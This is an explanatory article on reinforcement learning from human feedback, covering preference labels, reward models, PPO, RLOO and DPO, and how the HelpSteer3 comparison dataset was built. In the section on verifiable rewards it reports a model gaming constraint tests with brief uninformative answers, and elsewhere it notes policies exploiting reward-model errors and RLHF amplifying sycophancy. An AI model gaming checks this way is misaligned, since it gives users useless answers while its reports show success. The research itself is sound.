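# Human preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback: training for helpfulness as well as accuracy

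## Why a correct answer is not always the most helpful one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model to write more answers of the kind people picked. OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT, in 2022. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces its use from there to DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, three families of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The method appeals to developers mainly because it can teach qualities that no answer key records, such as clarity or a sensible length.

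Suppose a cook asks a chatbot, "My recipe says 350 °F but my oven is in Celsius. What do I set it to?" One answer is "About 180 °C, or 160 °C with the fan on." Another is "(350 − 32) × 5/9 °C." A third is "Set it to 200 °C, the standard equivalent of 350 °F. Let the oven heat up fully, and use the middle shelf so the top browns evenly." The first answer is correct and clear. The formula is also correct, and more exact, but the cook still has to do the calculation. The third answer is polished, but its temperature is more than 20 degrees too high.

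An answer is accurate if its statements are true, and helpful if it lets people do what they were trying to do. Helpfulness usually requires accuracy, since a cook who asks for 350 °F in Celsius and is told 200 °C may burn the cake. But scoring answers on accuracy alone can rank a less helpful answer above a more helpful one. A program that checks answers against the conversion formula and allows no rounding would pass 176.7 °C and fail 180 °C, even though 180 °C is easier to set on an oven.

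In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) distinguished helpfulness from truthfulness in their instructions to the people judging InstructGPT. They defined a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. This includes writing clearly, not rambling, and answering the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. They defined a truthful response as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead.

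The cook's question is called a *prompt*, and each answer is a *response*. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and training shifts probability from some responses to others. A *comparison* consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. The person who supplies the label is an *annotator*.

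Given a choice between the conversion formula and the answer 180 °C, almost any annotator will pick 180 °C, and the label records a preference that an accuracy check would miss. Given a choice between 180 °C and 200 °C, an annotator who does not know the conversion and does not look it up may well pick 200 °C, and the label will not reveal the mistake. Labels are also relative. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often just the better of those offered, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

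### The three stages in outline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled learning from human preferences up to deep neural networks. The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games to teach behaviour that people can recognise but struggle to specify as a formula, such as a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then applied the idea to language models that summarise Reddit posts.

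Training a language model to be helpful usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which annotators write good responses to a set of prompts and developers train the model to imitate them. Before this step, the model has only learned to predict the next word of existing text, which is a different skill from answering. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, a French prompt asks for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, responded with three more requests for stories.

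Imitation teaches a model to answer, but it treats serious and minor mistakes alike. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. Writing "200" where the demonstration has "180" counts as one wrong prediction, and so does writing "roughly" for "about".

In the next stage, annotators compare responses that the model has written, and developers use the labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how much annotators would like that response. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting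 too far from where it started.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model because people are slow. Christiano and colleagues judged it far too expensive to have a person score everything a system does in training. With a learned reward, their annotators gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. The last stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

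### What InstructGPT demonstrated

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators. Their demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts and their comparison set about 33,000. For each prompt in the comparison set, an annotator ranked four to nine responses, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the comparison prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the annotators wrote the rest.

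In the paper's best-known result, annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, a model more than a hundred times larger. Both models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful because they share an architecture, and the smaller one had few advantages other than its fine-tuning on human data.

Researchers usually express such results as a *win rate*, the share of cases in which a judge prefers a model's response to a reference response. A win rate of 50% means the judge prefers each equally often. People judged InstructGPT's responses, but many later evaluations use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads both responses and picks one. With either kind of judge, a win rate means little unless the reader knows what the reference responses were.

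InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0 and FLAN, two large collections of public datasets that turn tasks such as classification and question answering into written instructions. Each model was trained on roughly a million examples, many times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's data. Against the same supervised model, the T0 model won 26.8% of the time and the FLAN model 29.8%.

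These figures reflect differences in training tasks and prompts as well as the effect of preference training, so they don't show on their own that preference training beats training on right answers. The T0 and FLAN models lost to a reference model that was not trained on comparisons, so most of their deficit must come from the tasks and prompts they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues attribute it to datasets that favour tasks a program can mark and to too little variety among the inputs. The 73.4% figure is a closer measure of what comparisons add, because InstructGPT began as a supervised model of the same kind as the reference model and then went through the two later stages.

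The annotators may have preferred InstructGPT because it was trained to match their own taste. To test this, the researchers brought in a second group who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both were guessing at what the customers wanted.

What customers asked for helps explain the mismatch with public datasets. In the comparison set, 45.6% of prompts called for open-ended generation, such as a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, and 11.2% called for brainstorming. Closed question answering, where the answer is in a supplied text or a list of options, made up only 2.6%, or 8% when combined with classification and extraction, which also tend to have one right answer. Another 12.4% were open questions, which ranged from the capital of California to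 "Who was the best human who ever lived?" Even if every open question had a single right answer, about four-fifths of the prompts could not be graded against an answer key.

Those were developers trying out an interface in the early 2020s, and the mix has changed. Rijo (2026) examined OpenAI's data files on individual ChatGPT accounts in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. In September 2026, practical guidance was the largest category at 28.1% of requests, while writing made up 21.4% and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis made up 4.6%. The data leave out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so they probably understate technical use, as OpenAI notes in *Signals individual data* (2026).

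Requests for plain facts are common too. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that seeking information was one of the three largest uses. They distinguish it from practical guidance. In their example, the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same whoever asks, but a training plan has to suit the runner's goals and current fitness, so two good plans may have little in common.

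This does not mean that annotators chose appealing answers over true ones. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence is a little less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the gains as small but significant, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

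Truthfulness improved even though the annotators' instructions for labelling the training data ranked it below helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed the order. A likely reason for the gain is that an invented detail often makes a response visibly worse, so annotators mark the response down whichever criterion comes first. This effect is limited to errors that annotators notice.

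Research on summarisation supports the same conclusion. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate summaries separately for accuracy, coverage of the important points and coherence. Models trained on human feedback scored higher than supervised models on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. A summary can contain nothing false and still leave out the main point of the post, so coverage is a good example of a quality that models can learn from human comparisons but not from fact-checks. Overall, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

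Preference training can also produce answers that are correct but useless. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that the outcome was impossible to predict accurately, then listed the factors involved, and only then wrote that the pumpkin would break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions caused this hedging. They had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, which may have led annotators to favour hedged responses and the reward model to score them highly.

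### What a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace annotators with a *verifiable reward*, a score from an automatic check of correctness, such as comparing a final number with a known answer or running code against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. The check costs almost nothing to run and gives the same score every time, and developers know exactly what they are rewarding. A reward model only approximates what people want, and training tends to make the policy exploit its errors.

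Code can check answers to mathematics problems with known solutions, programs that come with tests, and whether a response follows instructions about form. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but not whether the poem is good. The same is true of the "engaging story" that Wang and colleagues use as their example, where a reader's preference depends on qualities such as pace and plot. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) notes that open-ended tasks may also have several quite different valid responses, each of which may satisfy a different part of the request, so a single pass-or-fail mark loses most of what a developer would want to know.

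Rewarding a model only for the parts of a response that can be checked can make its answers less helpful. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a project to build an in-house model for a company's everyday requests. The developers wrote programs to test whether the model obeyed constraints on its output and, at first, based the reward on those tests. Measured compliance rose quickly, but responses became much shorter because the model had learned to give brief, uninformative ones that passed the tests. One response included the required initials but did not answer the question.

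The same team had already tried training on preferences, using a method that learns directly from comparisons without a separate reward model. Compliance did not improve, and responses became about 50% longer. This is one project with one model, but each signal failed at what the other does well.

Much useful advice is only partly checkable. A doctor can list what a sound answer about chest pain should mention without fixing its wording. Developers turn such lists into scoring guides, or rubrics, and have a language model grade responses against them. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on partly checkable medical, legal and financial tasks. The grader that agreed most with the strongest models was not consistently the best one to train with. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study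 in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

The division between RLHF and verifiable rewards may be less strict than it looks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RLHF is now used mainly for open-ended conversation, and that verifiable rewards are the other main family of methods. In its experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Training on a mix of chat and mathematics prompts with one reward model kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains in conversation. It is not yet known whether these results hold for much larger models.

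Developers of larger models combine the two kinds of training in different ways. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe reinforcement learning across many task environments, followed by a separate RLHF stage. For Super, this stage was meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA included chat and general usability in the same reinforcement-learning stage as mathematics and code.

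## How comparisons become a reward and change the model

A comparison records which of two responses an annotator chose, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response on its own. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a score, r, and links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

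P(A beats B) is the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%.

The cook who asked for 350 °F in Celsius got three answers. A is "About 180 °C", B is the conversion formula, and C is the polished answer with the wrong temperature. If annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and A leads B by log 4, or about 1.39 points (all logarithms here are natural). If they prefer A to C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and A leads C by log 3, or about 1.10 points.

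The formula grew out of older research on how people choose, including how commuters choose a way to travel. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it by assuming that a person perceives each option's value as its score plus a random error, then picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. In this model, a choice of B therefore counts as the result of random error, even if the annotator sincerely and always prefers formulas.

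### Training the reward model

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's from a supervised model. They removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

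The expression after the minus sign is the log of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the reward model scores A and B equally and the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.69. If A leads by 1.39 points, the loss is 0.22 when the annotator picks A and 1.61 when the annotator picks B.

These penalties stop the gap from growing without limit. When annotators pick A 80% of the time, widening the gap beyond 1.39 lowers the loss a little on the labels that favour A but raises it more on the 20% that favour B. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed 80%.

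InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once, so each response appeared in several pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same responses kept recurring. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. This also saved computation, since the reward model then needed to process each response only once.

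The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to the cook's question would not change any predicted choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift also does not change the policy that training should produce. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and it does not show that a response is true. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the annotators' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

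### The objective and its ideal solution

The next step is to change the policy so that it writes higher-scoring responses without moving too far from where it began. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the starting policy writes response y, and let q(y) be the same probability for the policy in training. Training tries to maximise:

(average r(y) over responses drawn from q) − β × KL(q, p)

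KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

Σ means a sum over all possible responses. KL(q, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p. It is zero when the two are identical and grows when q gives more probability to responses that p rarely produced. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β allows more change. Developers average the whole expression over many prompts.

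Without the second term, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response. This would be a problem even if the labels were honest, because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, which usually comes from the starting policy or something close to it. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty and say that it also prevents a loss of variety. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) adds that responses become less coherent without the penalty.

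Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

Leaving that extra term aside, the objective has an exact solution. Call the ideal policy s:

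s(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

A response's new probability is proportional to its old probability, p(y), times exp(r(y) / β), where r(y) is its score. Dividing by Z, the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Raising a response's score by 1 point multiplies its probability, relative to the others, by about 2.7 if β is 1 and by about 7.4 if β is 0.5. A response with zero probability under the starting policy stays at zero however high its score.

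*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logs of the solution and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(s(y) / p(y)) + β log Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the terms in p cancel, leaving:

β log Z − β × KL(q, s)

Training cannot change the first part, because Z depends only on the starting policy, the scores and β. The second part is best when KL(q, s) is zero, which happens only when q equals s.

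*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution using Bayes' rule. The starting policy is the prior belief about what a good response looks like, and exp(r/β) is the weight of the new evidence. On this view, the penalty is part of the problem itself, because the prior should influence the result.

### The cook's question worked through

Suppose the starting policy gives A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, so 80% of its answers are correct. Annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and A to C 75% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. Then B scores −1.39 and C scores −1.10.

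With β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/3 for C. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives 0.300, 0.125 and 0.067, which add up to 0.492. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 61%, 25% and 14%. The share of correct answers rises from 80% to 86%, and the share of A, the correct answer that a cook can use, rises from 30% to about 61%.

The ideal policy is a compromise that scores higher on the objective, reward minus penalty, than either keeping the starting policy or always answering A. Keeping the starting policy gives an average reward of −0.91 and no penalty, for a total of −0.91. Always answering A gives the highest possible reward, 0, but a penalty of 1.20, for a total of −1.20. The ideal policy gives a reward of −0.50 and a penalty of 0.21, for a total of −0.71.

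Suppose instead that the annotators do not know the conversion, like the advice about the middle shelf, and prefer A to C only 40% of the time. If nothing else changes, the factor for C rises from 1/3 to 1.5, and the policy moves to about 41% A, 17% B and 41% C. Correct answers fall to 59%. The table adds the results for β = 0.5, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Start | Error noticed, β = 1 | Error noticed, β = 0.5 | Error missed, β = 1 | Error missed, β = 0.5 |
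|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 30% | 61% | 85% | 41% | 38% |
| B: correct but unusable | 50% | 25% | 9% | 17% | 4% |
| C: polished but wrong | 20% | 14% | 6% | 41% | 58% |
| All correct answers | 80% | 86% | 94% | 59% | 42% |

Every column uses the same algorithm. Halving β raises accuracy from 86% to 94% when the labels are good, but lowers it from 59% to 42% when they are bad. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from this solution to prove a theorem about models that agree with users' mistakes. It concludes that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create it.

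Accuracy can fall even when annotators prefer the right answer most of the time. In this example, the share of correct answers drops below its starting 80% if annotators prefer A to C less than about 65% of the time. At 60%, most labels still favour the right answer, but C gains more from B's decline than it loses to A. A shared taste for polish can reverse the order of the scores, whereas random mistakes only pull them closer together.

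Even with the careful annotators' labels, the wrong answer C scores higher (−1.10) than the correct formula B (−1.39), although nobody compared the two. Accuracy rises only because the starting policy can already write A. If it could write only B and C, in the same 5 to 2 proportion, training with β = 1 and the same scores would reduce correct answers from 71% to 65%.

The starting share of the wrong answer matters just as much. If C began at 1%, with A at 37% and B at 62%, the annotators who miss the error would raise C only to about 3%. Preference training multiplies probabilities, so labels that reward a mistake add less to its probability when the policy rarely makes it.

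### How PPO and RLOO approach the solution

Developers cannot simply calculate the ideal policy, because Z is a sum over every possible response, and even a short answer has far too many possible wordings. So they approach the solution by sampling responses from the policy and reinforcing those that score well. To include the penalty, they work with an adjusted reward:

R(y) = r(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y))

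A response loses reward if the policy has become much more likely to write it than it was at the start of training. In the example with good labels and β = 1, R is −0.71 for all three answers once the policy gives them probabilities of 61%, 25% and 14%. No answer then has an advantage over another, so training no longer changes the policy.

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate decision. The reward model scores only the complete response, so PPO trains another model, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. When a response scores higher than the critic predicted, PPO raises the probability of the tokens that led to it. It also limits each update through *clipping*, which removes any incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion. PPO typically requires holding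 four models in memory: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reward model and the critic.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) doesn't use the critic. It treats the whole response as one decision, samples several responses to the same prompt, and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Suppose the policy's first four responses to the cook are A, B, B and C, with rewards of 0, −1.39, −1.39 and −1.10. The other three responses average −1.29, so A gets an advantage of +1.29. Each B gets about −0.56 and C about −0.17. The update raises the probability of A and lowers the probabilities of B and C in proportion to their advantages.

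Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models mostly do not need PPO's protection against unstable updates. PPO's designers had in mind systems that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin the policy. A language model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so its updates are much steadier. In their experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm. Plain REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset, and RLOO also beat PPO throughout.

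Those experiments used Pythia and 7-billion-parameter Llama models on summaries and chat, which is a narrow basis for judging PPO in general. Later work still compares each response with others to the same prompt. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. R1's rewards came mainly from automatic checks, so comparing responses in this way works with or without human judgements.

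### Deriving DPO from the same solution

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the rearranged solution in the proof above:

r(y) = β log(s(y) / p(y)) + β log Z

Z is the obstacle, since nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for any two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the score of B from the score of A removes it:

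r(A) − r(B) = β log(s(A) / p(A)) − β log(s(B) / p(B))

The right-hand side contains only probabilities, and a language model can calculate the probability of any given text. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the reward model's loss and replaced the ideal policy s with the policy in training, q:

loss = −log σ(β log(q(winner) / p(winner)) − β log(q(loser) / p(loser)))

In effect, the policy is its own reward model. A response's implied score is high if training has made that response more likely than it was at the start. In the cook's example, A rises from 30% to 61%, which gives it an implied score of 0.71, and B falls from 50% to 25%, which gives it −0.68. The difference is 1.39, or log 4, which matches the annotators' 80% preference for A.

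Each DPO update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the update is larger when the policy's implied scores disagree with the label. At the start the implied scores are all zero, so every comparison gets a weight of 0.5. Once A's implied score exceeds B's by log 4, a label for A gets a weight of 0.2 and a label for B gets 0.8. Because 80% of the labels favour A, the updates in the two directions then balance and the gap stops growing. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

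DPO is still used regularly, particularly where budgets are small. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues applied it to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, froze a copy as the starting policy, and then ran DPO on the full pairs. DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because the policy writes no new responses during training.

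DPO's derivation assumes that q is the ideal policy for some reward, but the final loss does not enforce this. With comparisons between answers A, B and C, DPO fixes the ratios between their probabilities but not their total. A policy that gave the three answers 61%, 25% and 14% of the time would have the same loss as one that gave them 6.1%, 2.5% and 1.4% of the time, and the second policy could spend the remaining 90% on responses that no annotator saw.

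Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example of this. The starting policy writes two responses equally often and never writes a third, and the only label prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss allows almost any amount of probability on the third response, while the KL-penalised objective allows none, because the penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that started at zero. Real models are trained on many comparisons and share what they learn across responses, so they rarely fail this badly, but the risk grows when the comparisons cover little of what the policy can write.

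Experiments have given mixed results on how much this matters. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat DPO on all their datasets and models. Zeng and colleagues cite a comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness data in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's responses 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and the rest were ties. They recommend reinforcement learning for the best results, but note that developers can reduce the problem by running DPO online, on comparisons between the current policy's responses.

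### What a single score leaves out

PPO, RLOO and DPO all depend on the assumption that one number per response can represent what people want. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what that number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the design of the labelling page. The mathematical case for using a single number comes from a 1947 theorem, which requires preferences to be consistent in several ways. Lambert argues that almost none of the theorem's conditions hold here, since people's preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the choice is framed.

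A comparison label doesn't record the annotator's reasons. Two annotators may both choose C over A, one because she thinks 200 °C is right and the other because he liked the tip about the shelf. A developer who knew this could teach the model to say 180 °C and keep the tip. But the labels are identical, so the reward model has to infer from other comparisons whether to favour tips or high temperatures. When evaluating InstructGPT, annotators also marked whether each response invented facts or broke a constraint in the request, but the reward model's loss function has no term for such marks.

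Strength of preference is lost as well. Many annotation forms ask how much better one response is, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" for training. The Bradley-Terry model recovers a kind of strength from how often people agree, which is different from how strongly they prefer a response. If 95% of annotators slightly prefer a tidier layout, the tidy response leads by 2.9 points. If 60% see that one response gives an oven temperature that will ruin the cake and 40% don't notice, the correct response leads by only 0.4 points, so the serious preference has about a seventh of the influence of the trivial one.

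A partial remedy is to subtract a margin from the score gap inside the loss. The margin is larger for stronger preferences, which trains the reward model to score those pairs further apart. Lambert covers this variant of the loss in his book on RLHF.

The score also averages over people. An 80% preference for A over B might mean that each person picks A about 80% of the time, or that four-fifths of users want the number (A) and one-fifth are engineers who always want the formula (B). Both cases give the same scores and the same policy, which answers with B about a quarter of the time. In the second case, the policy sends the formula to a random quarter of users, when it should always send it to the engineers and never to the others. The policy can do better only if the prompt shows who is asking and the comparisons include enough prompts of that kind.

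Sometimes no set of scores can fit the averages. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people and three responses, which could be a short answer, a detailed one and a table. The first person ranks them table, short, detailed. The second ranks them detailed, table, short, and the third short, detailed, table. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to table, and two prefer table to short. No scores can match all three majorities, because the short answer would have to score higher than itself. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score, and the policy learns nothing from the comparisons even though each person had clear preferences.

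One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to predict which of two responses will win when it is given both together, then searches for a policy that no other policy can reliably beat. Zeng and colleagues cite a summarisation experiment in which a model trained this way beat one trained with ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. The method can use all three people's labels, but the search is a contest between two policies and is harder to keep stable.

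How much these differences reduce a reward model's accuracy depends on how varied the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues divided theirs into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. The drop is small, but the researchers had hired all the annotators through the same screening test, so it is weak evidence about differences among the public.

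Finally, a response can win a comparison and still be wrong, because it only has to be better than the other one. Suppose the cook's two options are 200 °C and 250 °C. An annotator who knows the conversion will correctly choose 200 °C, which is closer to the right answer of 180 °C, but the form gives no way to mark both options wrong. Suppose also that the starting policy answers 180 °C 20% of the time, 200 °C 50% and 250 °C 30%, and that annotators prefer 200 °C to 250 °C 90% of the time. No comparison includes 180 °C, so its score depends on what the reward model has learned elsewhere. If the reward model scores 180 °C as highly as 200 °C, then with β = 1 the trained policy gives the wrong answer of 200 °C 68% of the time. If it scores 180 °C only as highly as 250 °C, the figure is 90%.

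## Designing the comparison task

The cook's answer of 200 °C could win because no comparison included 180 °C. Developers choose the annotators, the instructions they follow and the responses they compare, and a reward model can learn only from the choices those annotators make. Most companies keep these decisions private. NVIDIA published an unusually full account of its own with HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 comparisons released in 2025. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for training models.

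### Where the prompts come from

Wang and colleagues took HelpSteer3's prompts from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. ShareGPT contains about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered up to April 2023, and WildChat-1M contains about a million, the latest from April 2024. General requests make up 46% of the dataset, code 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%.

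Prompts from real users have the vague wording and odd mixture of topics that a deployed model will receive. Developers without users have to invent prompts. For the first InstructGPT models, OpenAI asked annotators to write them, basing some on the plans people had described when joining its waiting list. Once customers were sending instructions, Ouyang and colleagues used those, taking at most 200 from each customer so that none dominated.

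The prompts should also resemble the ones the policy will train on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that results dropped significantly when the mix of prompts used for reinforcement learning differed from the mix used to train the reward model. The age of the prompts matters too. HelpSteer3's multilingual prompts date from 2023 or earlier, and annotators judged many of the response pairs nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that people asked the weaker models of the time for easier things, which left less room for one response to beat another.

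HelpSteer3's annotators skip unsafe requests, requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and anything that needs knowledge from after July 2024. These exclusions are sensible for a public dataset, but they leave a reward model trained on it with almost no examples of the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

### Which models write the responses

For each prompt, two different models from a pool of 17 wrote the responses. The models ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, and their terms all allowed commercial use of their output. This mixture suits a public dataset because it has to serve many developers. A team training one particular model usually wants *on-policy* data instead. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines this as pairs written by the policy being trained or a recent checkpoint of it, while Lambert uses the term more loosely for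 responses from the same family of models.

One reason to prefer on-policy data is that training multiplies the probabilities the policy already assigns, as the mathematics in the last section shows. Labels that penalize the conversion formula therefore achieve little if the policy never writes it. If the policy often omits the fan setting, comparisons between its own answers are the most likely to reveal this. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that some errors arise only after the model's own opening words, so training on a fixed set of other text may not correct them.

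*CroCo* (2026) tested the idea by changing only the source of the responses. EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own responses. When it trained on responses from another model, aya-3B, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often flat or slightly negative. Yet aya-3B came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses, which supports the paper's conclusion that the origin of the data mattered more than its quality.

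A weaker model may gain more at first from a fixed dataset than from on-policy data, meaning its own responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on several small models, using a public dataset as the fixed one. Training on its own responses raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 24.6% to 34.0%, while training on the fixed data raised it to only 27.7%. Zephyr, a weaker model, rose from 8.1% to 13.7% on its own responses but to 20.8% on the fixed data. After that first round on fixed data, Zephyr reached 33.3% with its own responses but only 23.8% with more fixed data. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs variety early on and high-quality pairs later. A preference model supplied all the labels, so the result may not carry over exactly to human labels.

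Collecting human labels on every new checkpoint would be slow and expensive. A common compromise is to generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with existing data. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from supervised models, with some from models already trained with PPO. Developers who rely on public comparisons can at least build the reward model from the same base model as the policy. In the experiments in *RewardBench 2*, a mismatch between the two base models hurt training more than a mismatch in prompts.

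Two responses from one model may be too similar to be worth comparing. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and ran the same everyday prompts through 21 models. The models' English responses reflected values that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. Asking a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Data from one model prompted in this way was better for learning differing preferences than ordinary samples from all 21.

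The same method should work for differences in length or layout. Another option is to discard pairs of near-identical answers before anyone labels them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised answers, used a language model to screen 100 pairs for each participant and keep the 15 with the most substantial differences.

### Who annotates

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions worked on HelpSteer3. The data company Scale AI supplied annotators for general prompts, science and code, and the translation company Translated supplied them for other languages. Some faults, such as an error in a database query, take training to find. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent.

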